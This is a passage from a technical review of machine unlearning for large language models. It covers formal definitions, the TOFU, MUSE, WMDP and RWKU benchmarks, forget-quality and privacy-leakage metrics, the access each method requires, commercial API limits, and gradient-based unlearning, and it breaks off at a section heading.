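# Side Effects and Access Requirements of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models

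## What unlearning is and how forgetting and damage are measured

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data, without training it again from scratch. Researchers worked on this more than twenty years ago for small classifiers, under the name "decremental learning". Large language models have increased the demand for unlearning, but it is much harder in them because of how they store what they have learned.

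A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. The model generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training runs the model over existing text and adjusts the weights, step by step, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Pretraining is the long first round of training, on text from much of the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on a narrower collection, such as customer-service dialogues or a set of biographies.

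A trained model can't be treated like a database, although its training data can. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find one training example in the weights and delete it. An unlearning request therefore starts with a description of what to remove. The forget set is the data or knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set is data whose effect on the model should stay.

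### Who asks for unlearning

The oldest motive is privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data as well. Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still open to debate, and that scrapping a whole model because one person among many thousands objected would be an extreme application of it. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 on broader privacy grounds, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court later overturned the decision.

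In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) have in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about it. They doubt that "forgetting" even has a clear meaning for a former president, who appears in a great many documents.

Copyright is a second reason for unlearning. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and a publisher who wins such a case might want the articles removed from the model as well as from the training files. A third reason is dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want models to lose information that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Developers already train models to refuse requests for such information, but users find phrasings that get past the refusals (jailbreaks).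 A model without the information could reveal little even when jailbroken.

These requesters have different needs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that complying with data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may only require controlling what the model outputs. Much of the confusion in the field comes from this difference.

### The formal goal

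The obvious way to make a model forget is to remove the forget set from the training data and train a new model, which the forget set cannot have influenced. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, however, and deletion requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who request deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each request, so the developer has to finish the first job before starting the second. Unlearning therefore tries to approximate, at lower cost, the model that retraining would have produced. That model, called the retrained reference, is the standard for judging the result.

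Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D outside F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on R yields a probability distribution over models. An unlearning procedure is exact if, when applied to a model trained on D, it produces models with the same distribution as training on R. This requirement is strict, and Xu and colleagues point out that agreement between two models on a finite list of prompts does not show that it has been met.

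Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement. One picks a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance τ, and asks that the distance between the unlearned models and the retrained ones be at most τ. The distance may concern the weights themselves, or only behaviour, meaning the outputs over some range of prompts. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set S of possible outcomes that

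Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Proofs of this kind exist mostly for small classifiers, and Bogen and colleagues observe that they do not carry over readily to generative models. In practice, researchers therefore test whether two language models are "approximately indistinguishable" by running both and comparing their outputs, but only on the questions they choose to ask.

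Under this definition, a perfectly unlearned model may still know about the target, because a model retrained without the target data may know about it too. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image model's training data, and the new model might still produce something that looks like him. Blocking certain outputs may also not be enough to meet the definition. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking the answers to those problems is easy, but the solutions may have made the model better at mathematics in general. Under the definition, the model can keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too.

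### Looser uses of the word

Many papers on language models use "unlearning" for work that has no retrained model as a reference. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as unavoidable because retraining a large model is infeasible and outsiders cannot see the training data. It therefore restates the goal as making the model stop memorizing the content to be forgotten while preserving everything else. That is a reasonable engineering target, but it covers several quite different operations, which we can distinguish using a single case.

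Suppose a model has learned from a forget set that an invented novelist, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The retrained reference, whose training data did not include her name, will most likely guess when asked for her genre, perhaps correctly. Suppression lowers the probability of "historical fiction" in answers about her, regardless of what the model outputs instead. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I do not know the answer", which sounds honest but is probably not how the reference would respond. Editing replaces the old fact with a new one, so the model now names romance. All three methods stop the model from revealing the fact when the question is asked in this form, but none aims to match the reference's behaviour.

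For real rather than invented subjects, it is also hard to say exactly what a model should forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether an instruction to "forget Stephen King" covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Similarly, if a model must lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. These are policy decisions, and retraining a model cannot settle them. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Common usage is broader, and it is disputed whether the term should exclude most methods that leave the weights unchanged, as their definition would.

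### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of data, questions and scores for comparing methods. *PreUnlearn* (2026) separates two designs. In one, researchers first fine-tune a model on the material, so that they know exactly where the knowledge came from, and then try to remove it. In the other, they try to remove something that an off-the-shelf model learned in pretraining. The first design is artificial, but it makes a retrained reference practical, because researchers can produce one by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the retain set only. They do not have to repeat pretraining, which takes most of the compute, because it did not include the forget set.

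TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, follows the first design. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In an early trial, the invented authors were too alike, mostly born in the 1970s and with book titles that often contained "whispers" and "echoes", so the team fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. Fine-tuning on the finished set raised Llama-2-7B's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set is 1, 5 or 10% of the data (2, 10 or 20 authors), and the remaining authors form the retain set. Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on world facts, test for damage to knowledge less related to the target. TOFU offers unusual control but is less realistic, because its facts are few, short and recently learned.

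Lee and colleagues built MUSE around longer and more natural texts. Its NEWS part uses BBC articles from after August 2023, and its BOOKS part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan encyclopedia as the retain set. They chose starting models that had not seen the texts, so MUSE also has a retrained reference. Three of its six criteria reflect what the data's owner wants: the model should not continue passages word for word, answer questions about their content, or reveal that they were in the training data. The other three, which matter to whoever runs the model, are performance on the retain set, behaviour as the forget set grows, and behaviour under successive requests.

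MUSE shows why a score of zero on the forgotten material is the wrong target. On NEWS, the original model scored 58.4 for verbatim overlap and 63.9 for knowledge. The retrained reference model, which had never read the articles to be forgotten, still scored 20.8 and 33.1, because some continuations are guessable and some answers are common knowledge. Two of the methods that Lee and colleagues tried brought both scores to 0.0, but they also brought the score on the retain set to 0.0, because the models had stopped giving usable answers to anything.

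WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, follows the second design. Li and colleagues paid experts to write about 4,000 four-way multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material and closely related topics, but not the material itself, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on these questions is low, ideally near the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy is preserved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with technical papers and documents from the dangerous fields as the forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set. There is no retrained reference, and building one is hardly possible because nobody can list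 every pretraining document that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology. WMDP can therefore show that a capability has dropped on these questions, but not that the model resembles one that never had it. Li and colleagues also caution that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since the model may contain the individual pieces of knowledge but be unable to combine them.

*RWKU* also works on off-the-shelf models, and its targets are 200 famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) supply only each person's name, with no forget set to train on and no retain set to protect. They argue that a real requester could seldom produce either, and that handing over sensitive documents so that a model can forget them risks a second leak. Their workaround is to have the model write passages about the person and use those as the forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 probes of the targets,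 more than half of them adversarial (role play, reversed questions, misleading prefixes), and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge that should survive. It has no retrained reference either. Its strength is in testing whether suppression holds up under adversarial questioning and how far the harm spreads to related people and works.

### Truth ratio and forget quality

Most of the numbers that researchers quote from TOFU rest on one quantity, the truth ratio. For each question Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five wrong answers in the same form. For the novelist above, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and a wrong version has "Romance" at the end. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording that the model trained on. The truth ratio is then

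truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased right answer),

where each probability is first adjusted for the answer's length, so that a long answer does not lose merely by being long.

If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.10 and the right answer 0.40, the ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and the right answer is clearly more likely. After unlearning, the figures might be 0.12 and 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.80 and makes the answers almost equally likely. Real ratios are closer together. In *Nullify* (2026), the ratios of a model that had memorized the forget set peaked at about 0.56 to 0.58, while those of the retrained reference centred on 0.90 or 0.91. A higher ratio on the forget set usually indicates better forgetting, but only up to the level of the reference. A ratio of 3 would mean that the wrong answers were on average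 three times as likely as the right one, which there is no reason to expect from an untrained model.

The term "truth ratio" has more than one definition. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that many later papers use, defines it as the right answer's probability divided by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities. Under this definition, a high ratio means that the knowledge is still there.

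Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained reference, over all questions in the forget set. Each model has a cumulative curve showing the share of questions with a ratio below each value, and D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions, a gap of 0.10 yields about 0.27, a gap of 0.20 about 0.0007, and a gap of 0.30 about 0.00000003.

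A forget quality of 0.99 means that this test, on these questions, found no sign of a difference from the reference. It does not mean that 99% of the material was forgotten or that there is a 99% chance the unlearning worked. By convention, anything above 0.05 passes. Low values are also easy to misread because the formula is steep. A method can move a model most of the way to the reference and still score 0.0007, and a method that overshoots can score as badly as one that did nothing. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) states that forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude". The same gap also produces different p-values for different numbers of questions, which matters when comparing splits.

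Maini and colleagues give two reference points. The p-value was 0.90 when they compared two different models, both fine-tuned on the same 90% of the authors, on questions about those authors. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split when they compared a model that had seen the forget set with one that had not. Because the range is so wide, many papers report logarithms instead, though not all in the same way. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) uses "forget quality" to mean the base-10 logarithm, so a p-value of 10⁻¹⁹ appears as −19. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports the negative logarithm, where lower is better, and a small Llama model starts at 20.8 on the 10% split before any unlearning.

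A more basic concern is that forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of a handful of prepared sentences, not from what the model writes. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* found that the result shifts considerably depending on whether the original answers or the paraphrases are used. In the comparison by *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, one method passed the test on the smallest split with a score of 0.58 although its answers were largely gibberish. Forget quality is therefore worth little on its own, and Maini and colleagues always plot it against a measure of what the model kept.

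### Model utility

The second measure, model utility, combines nine numbers, with three scores for each of three sets of questions (the retained invented authors, real authors, and world facts). The first score is the probability of the correct answer. The second score is ROUGE, here the share of the correct answer's words that reappear in order in the model's output. The third score is one minus the truth ratio, with negative values set to zero, because a preference for the truth is desirable on these questions.

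Maini and colleagues combine the nine scores with a harmonic mean, which is nine divided by the sum of the reciprocals, so that eight good scores can't mask a collapse in the ninth. If eight scores are 0.80 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72, which suggests only mild damage, but the harmonic mean is 9 / (8/0.80 + 1/0.05) = 9/30 = 0.30. If the ninth score falls to 0.01, the ordinary average barely changes, but the harmonic mean drops to 0.08.

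However, a drop in model utility cannot be traced to a cause from the number alone. A fall from 0.80 to 0.30 might come from one ruined component or from a general decline, and these would need different remedies. Model utility can also miss damage, because all nine scores concern short factual answers, mostly about writers. A model could lose much of its ability to program or to follow a long argument while its model utility stayed high. Model utility therefore measures only part of collateral damage, which is the loss of knowledge or ability that the unlearning was not meant to remove.

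### Perplexity and membership inference

Two other kinds of score don't require prepared wrong answers. The first is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each token in the text. If every token got probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If every token got 0.05, it is 20. A rise in perplexity on ordinary text is a sign of damage, but some rise on the forget set is intended, and the reference again sets the proper level.

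Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their illness, even if the model never repeats any of the record. The simplest attack flags texts with unusually low loss (the average in the perplexity calculation, before the exponential), because models predict texts better after training on them. Min-K% Prob, a refinement that Lee and colleagues use, scores a text using only its least probable tokens.

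To turn the attack into a score, they compare the forget set with similar texts that the model never saw. The usual summary is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. In their orientation it equals the chance that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker can only guess. On NEWS the AUC was close to 0 for the original model, which recognized the forget set nearly every time, and 0.47 for the retrained reference. The privacy-leakage score, PrivLeak, is the relative difference:

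PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference) / AUC of the reference.

If the reference has 0.50 and the unlearned model 0.25, PrivLeak is −50%, and the forget set still looks too familiar. If the unlearned model has 0.75, PrivLeak is +50%, and the forget set looks stranger than text the model has never seen. This is also a failure, because the unnatural unfamiliarity reveals that somebody tried to erase the text. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%. The original model scored −99.8%, and one of the methods they tested reached 105.8%. The score requires both a retrained reference and unseen texts closely matched to the forget set. Dorna and colleagues point out that people rarely have either outside benchmarks.

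### How well the scores track knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve such scores. They trained 30 small models on TOFU facts that included the 10% forget set, in varied forms such as paraphrases and prose biographies, and 30 more without the forget-set facts. They then checked how well each score separated the two groups. Their version of the truth ratio did best, at 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The membership-inference scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, and plain ROUGE reached 0.79, partly because a model can match the wording of an answer and still get the fact wrong.

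They then took unlearned models that looked successful and either stored the weights at lower precision or trained the models briefly on the forget set again. A trustworthy score should change little at lower precision, and after retraining it should not recover faster than it does for a model learning the facts for the first time. The truth ratio did poorly on the retraining test, with 0.43 out of 1. The best score overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. It reached 0.92 for telling the groups apart and 0.68 on the retraining test.

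These results come from one model size and one data set, and they concern OpenUnlearning's version of the truth ratio, so they do not transfer directly to forget quality. They have still changed practice. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) labels forget quality and model utility "legacy" scores and reports them beside the newer ones, mainly to allow comparison with earlier work.

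## What access each kind of method needs

The company that trained a model can edit all of its weights, while a business that rents the model over the internet may only be able to write instructions and check the replies. Either may be asked to make the model forget something, and their access determines which methods they can use.

### From sending text to writing weights

Ordinary chatbot users have the least access, since they can only send text and read the replies. They can use this access to try to extract information, but they can't make the model unlearn something for other users, because their instructions affect only their own conversations.

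Someone who builds a service on top of a model has more control. They write the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before each user's message. They can also add filters, which are programs that check users' questions or the model's replies. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) groups prompts and filters as "guardrails". Neither requires access to the model's internal workings.

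The next level of access is reading the logits for the whole vocabulary at each generation step. Log probabilities work just as well, because at any one step they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, and shifting all the logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

The next level of access after the logits is the embeddings. A model first uses a table to replace each token with a long list of numbers, called the token's embedding. Someone who can supply embeddings directly can give the model inputs that no text would produce. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, which each produce more lists of numbers, called activations. Someone who can read and overwrite activations can intervene partway through the calculation.

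Gradients, which training relies on, show how a small change in each weight or input value would change the loss. Computing them means working backwards through every layer, so it normally requires having the weights on a machine one controls. The last level of access is writing new weights, which means replacing the stored numbers and deploying the changed model.

### Methods that leave the weights alone but need inside access

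Several unlearning methods that leave a model's weights unchanged still need more than the ability to send it text. Qiu and colleagues describe one such method, SPUL, which optimizes a soft prompt, a short run of embeddings that the operator places next to the user's text and that usually corresponds to no words. The search for this prompt uses gradients through the whole model, so the operator needs almost the same access as for fine-tuning. Using the prompt afterwards still requires a model that accepts embeddings as input.

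Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, avoid the gradients but not the embeddings. Their method, ECO, adds a disturbance of strength σ to the embeddings of any prompt that a classifier flags as being about the target. To choose σ, they measure the distance d between the model's scores and those expected from a retrained reference (on a multiple-choice test, this could be the score from guessing). They run the model at two nearby strengths and estimate the slope as

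slope ≈ [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ.

If d is 0.34 at a strength of 0.9 and 0.30 at 1.1, the slope is −0.2, so the strength should go up. Two ordinary runs of the model replace the backward calculation. This takes little compute because there is only one number to tune, whereas a soft prompt has thousands.

Logit adjustment is the other common case. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) shifts the main model's logits by the difference between the outputs of two small auxiliary models, one that has learned the forget set and one that has not. The method needs the main model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, but not its gradients or activations. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar method, δ-Unlearning, as applying its correction to a "black-box" model. It does not need access to the model's weights, but an interface that returns only text would not be enough.

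A list of the most likely tokens is a poor substitute for the full set. Suppose the main model ranks "romance" fiftieth, with a probability of 0.001, and the auxiliary models would multiply that probability by 200. "Romance" would then be a leading candidate, but it would be missing from a list of the main model's top twenty tokens.

### Minimum access and data

The table lists the least access to the main model that each family of methods needs, along with the data and any other models the family uses. Where preparing a method takes more access than running it, the table lists both levels.

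| Method family | Lowest access to the main model | New values for its weights? | Data | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid a topic | System prompt | No | A description of the target | None |
| Altered examples in the prompt | Control of the prompt | No | Examples from the forget and retain sets | None |
| Input or output filter | Control of the traffic in and out | No | A list of names, or both sets to train a classifier | Sometimes a classifier or second language model |
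| Logit adjustment | Logits for the whole vocabulary | No | Usually both sets | One or two auxiliary models |
| Corrupted embeddings | Input embeddings | No | Retain set, and forget set or an imitation of it | Prompt classifier |
| Suppressing internal features | Activations | No | Both sets, to choose the features | Sparse autoencoder |
| Learned soft prompt | Gradients to prepare, embeddings to run | No | Usually both sets | None |
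| Adapter on frozen weights | Gradients to prepare, loading the adapter to run | No, unless merged | Forget set, usually retain set | Sometimes an input detector |
| Fine-tuning to forget | Gradients and writing weights | Yes | Forget set, usually retain set | Sometimes a frozen copy of the original |
| Direct editing of weights | Writing weights | Yes | Text for checking the chosen features | Often a sparse autoencoder |
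| Distilling an adjusted model | Gradients and writing weights | Yes | Both sets | Auxiliary models, during preparation |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognizable topics. Building one takes considerable work. PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to edit weights directly, appears to take much less work than fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out training the autoencoder.

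SISA does not fit in the table because it requires control of the original training. Qiu and colleagues explain that it divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. When a deletion request arrives, the developer restarts training from a copy that the forget set never influenced. This provides a strong guarantee, but only if the developer planned for it before training.

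Data can be as hard to obtain as access to the model. Xu and colleagues note that a method without the model's real training data must use a substitute as its retain set or drop the part of its objective that protects other abilities. A substitute protects only what it covers. O3, which combines adapters with an input detector, needs only the forget set, but its detector must identify which prompts should activate the adapters.

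The auxiliary models' training also has to suit the dataset. For MUSE, Merchant and Levy trained one auxiliary model on the forget set and the other on the retain set. TOFU's retain set is about nine times as large as its forget set, so models trained the same way would have differed mainly in how much training they had received. For TOFU, they trained one model on both sets and the other on the retain set only. The auxiliary models don't have to come from the main model's developer. Models from three other families, with their tokens matched to the main model's vocabulary, did nearly as well as those from the same family.

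Some methods are awkward for privacy requests because the operator must keep the information a person asked to have removed, or a model that has learned it. Logit adjustment that uses a small model trained on the forget set requires the operator to keep that model for as long as the service runs. A filter that matches names has to store the names of the people who asked for removal. Weight-changing methods need the forget set only until the update is finished and tested, though the operator may want to keep some of it to check later that the information has not returned.

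### What commercial interfaces allow in 2026

The leading providers all let customers steer a model with instructions. Anthropic's *Messages* documentation has a field for the system prompt, Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* has a "system instruction", and OpenAI's *Changelog* refers to a top-level instructions field. Customers can also run filters on their own servers. Google's interface accepts text, images, audio and video, but not customer-supplied embeddings, so customers cannot use soft prompts or ECO through it.

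Log probabilities have become harder to get. OpenAI's release notes of September 3, 2026 state that GPT-6 Astra does not support them, and the November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells customers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The restriction seems to date back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's forum.

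Google also restricted access to log probabilities after briefly offering it. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Developers later began to receive an error message saying that the feature was not supported for the model, and one of them posted it in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. Google's reference page, which also covers Gemini 4, still lists the field but does not make clear whether Gemini 4 returns the values. Where the feature does work, it returns at most 20 candidates per step.

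Customers therefore cannot use full logit adjustment through these interfaces, even where some log probabilities are still available. The same limits also restrict measurement. For example, TOFU's truth ratio requires answer probabilities, which a customer who sees only text does not have. Providers may have a privacy reason to withhold these scores, since doing so hampers membership inference attacks by outsiders that depend on them.

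OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed the service to new organizations on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A customer who used fine-tuning for unlearning will then need another method for the replacement model.

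None of these limits apply to providers, who have every level of access to their own models, or to a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own or rented hardware.

### Three cases that strain the distinction

An adapter is a small set of new numbers that someone trains while the original weights stay fixed. In the common form, LoRA, a layer that would normally multiply its input x by a matrix W also applies two thin matrices, A and B. The layer's output becomes

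Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a typical width of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

The operator can keep the adapter separate or add BA to W, as in the equation, and store the sum. The two versions give the same answers apart from rounding. The separate version is weight-preserving because it leaves the original weights as they were, while the merged version is weight-changing. The separate version is also easier to undo. Qiu and colleagues warn that switching off an added component can bring the forgotten content back. To undo the merged version, someone who holds the merged weights also needs the adapter so that they can subtract it. O3 cannot simply merge its adapters, because its detector turns them on only for some prompts.

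An adapter can also be the source of the knowledge to be removed. If a company trained only an adapter on its customer records, deleting the adapter leaves a model that never saw them. Qiu and colleagues describe designs that combine this idea with SISA, so the developer only has to retrain the added parts.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains on them, and the customer receives the name of a new model to call. The new model has new weights or a new adapter, but the customer never sees them and may have no way of telling which it is. This kind of access doesn't fit the usual order of access levels, because the customer can cause a change in weights but cannot read logits. The customer can supply refusals or harmless substitute answers as training examples, but cannot set an objective for the model's activations, as many unlearning methods do. The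 provider's original model also stays in service for everyone else.

The third case is an adjusted model that someone distills into new weights. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Merchant and Levy used the main model with adjusted logits as the teacher and the main model itself as the student, and trained the student on the forget set. Training requires gradients, permission to write weights and both auxiliary models, but the resulting single model needs no adjustment when it runs. If the operator deploys this model, the method counts as weight-changing, even though the target behaviour came from a weight-preserving method.

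### Who unlearns and who tries to recover

Someone trying to recover the unlearned information may have more or less access than the party doing the unlearning. Thaker and colleagues assume that users can only send questions and read answers, and that they don't try to break the safeguards. Liu and colleagues assume a harder case in which users may attempt jailbreaks and see logits for the tokens in the reply, but not the weights. Anyone who claims that a method works should state which of these situations the claim covers. For example, a filter can block someone who has to use the service it protects, but not someone who has the weights and can run the model without the filter.

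A provider that serves a closed model and has never released its weights can use any method in the table, and can combine them. Liu and colleagues stress speed, because a popular service may keep exposing the information to users until the problem is fixed. The provider could install a filter the same day while it prepares a change to the weights. Thaker and colleagues argue that the outputs are what matter when the public can reach a model only through an interface, and that both kinds of method could in principle protect the data. They acknowledge that a user might still learn something by comparing the model's answers before and after the change. The provider must also deal with saved copies of the old model and any versions it fine-tuned for customers.

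A company renting that model can do much less. It can write the system prompt, filter questions and replies, and delete the material from its own document stores, caches and logs. Xu and colleagues distinguish the parts of a system that a removal request covers from the parts that the operator can modify and inspect, and the company does not control the provider's weights. If the provider says it has removed the information, the company has few ways to verify this. The company can reasonably claim that its own service no longer gives out the information, but not that the model has forgotten it. Anyone who rents the same model directly will not encounter the company's filter.

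A developer that has released a model's weights can apply any unlearning method to its own copy and publish the result, but it cannot alter the copies that others have downloaded. Thaker and colleagues conclude that unlearning may then be moot for privacy requests, because the data remains in the earlier version. Xu and colleagues note that comparing two versions of a model can reveal which features the developer removed, so publishing the new version may also help someone who has both to find the removed data.

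Releasing a model's weights gives more people the means to unlearn. A hospital or publisher with its own copy can compute gradients, train an adapter or rewrite the weights without asking anyone, although this affects only that copy. Publishing a corrected version can still be worthwhile when the concern is harmful knowledge. Thaker and colleagues point out that businesses that build applications have reason to adopt an updated model, both to protect their users and to limit their liability. People who want the harmful knowledge have no such reason and can keep the old files. To keep information from them, a developer has to remove it from the weights before the first release, since a system prompt or filter on the developer's servers is not part of the download.

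## Methods that change the weights

A developer who can change a model's weights can retrain it from scratch. Most other methods adjust the existing weights with further training.

### Retraining and data shards

Retraining, the exact method, takes almost as much compute as the original training run even when the forget set is small, since removing 1% of the training data reduces the compute by only about 1%.

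SISA reduces the amount of retraining by training a separate model on each part, or shard, of the data and combining the models' predictions when the system runs. The developer adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a copy of the model after each slice. If the forget set lies in the fourth slice of shard 7, the developer returns to the copy of that shard's model saved after the third slice and resumes training without the forget set. The other shards' models stay as they are.

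Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. Suppose there are ten shards and 20 requests, each for one randomly placed record. A given shard contains none of those records with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so on average almost nine of the ten shards need some retraining. A single request can affect as many shards if its target appears throughout the data, as a celebrity or a famous novel does. Sharding is also a poor fit for language models, because each of the ten models would learn from only a tenth of the text and all ten would have to run to generate each token. Qiu and colleagues report that existing sharding methods mostly cover the later training of a base model, because pretraining is so large and complex.

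### Gradient ascent

Most current methods descend from gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Let θ stand for all the weights and p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training lowers the prediction loss

ℓ(θ) = −log p_θ(y|x)

by moving the weights in small steps against its gradient, ∇ℓ. Gradient ascent takes examples from the forget set and moves the weights the other way:

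new θ = θ + η·∇ℓ(θ),

where η is the step size. This amounts to minimizing the average of log p_θ(y|x) over the forget set. The hope is that reversed steps will undo what the model learned from those examples.

However, the prediction loss has no upper bound, so a further step can always raise it. The loss is 0.7 when the answer has probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, 23 at 10⁻¹⁰ and 230 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The steps also don't shrink as the answer becomes less likely. For a single token with probability p, gradient ascent pushes the token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. In normal training, the same factor slows learning as p approaches 1. In gradient ascent, it makes the push strongest on answers that already have little probability.

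Anyone using gradient ascent has to decide when to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked the method on TOFU step by step. On the 1% split (two authors), forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. On the larger splits, it never reached 0.05. They found no pattern that would predict the best stopping point for a new case.

### Gradient difference

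The usual first remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. This method, gradient difference, minimizes

average over the forget set of log p_θ(y|x) + λ · average over the retain set of −log p_θ(y|x),

where λ, zero or larger, sets how much the retain set counts. Some versions replace the retain term with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p_0 for the original model's probabilities, one common form is

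KL = Σ_v p_0(v) · log [p_0(v) / p_θ(v)],

summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over positions in the retain set. The ordinary retain term trains the model to predict the retain text well. The KL term trains it to predict as it did before, including where it was wrong, and requires the original model's outputs for comparison.

A retain term discourages damage but leaves the forget term unbounded below. Suppose the average log probability per token falls from −0.1 to −20 on the forget set, while the loss per token rises from 1 to 5 on the retain set. With λ = 1, the objective improves from 0.9 to −15, even though perplexity on the retain set rises from 2.7 to 148. A larger λ delays this damage but also slows forgetting, and no fixed value suits the whole run. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured a forget quality of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for gradient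 difference on TOFU's 5% split, hardly better than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ for plain gradient ascent.

### Negative preference optimization

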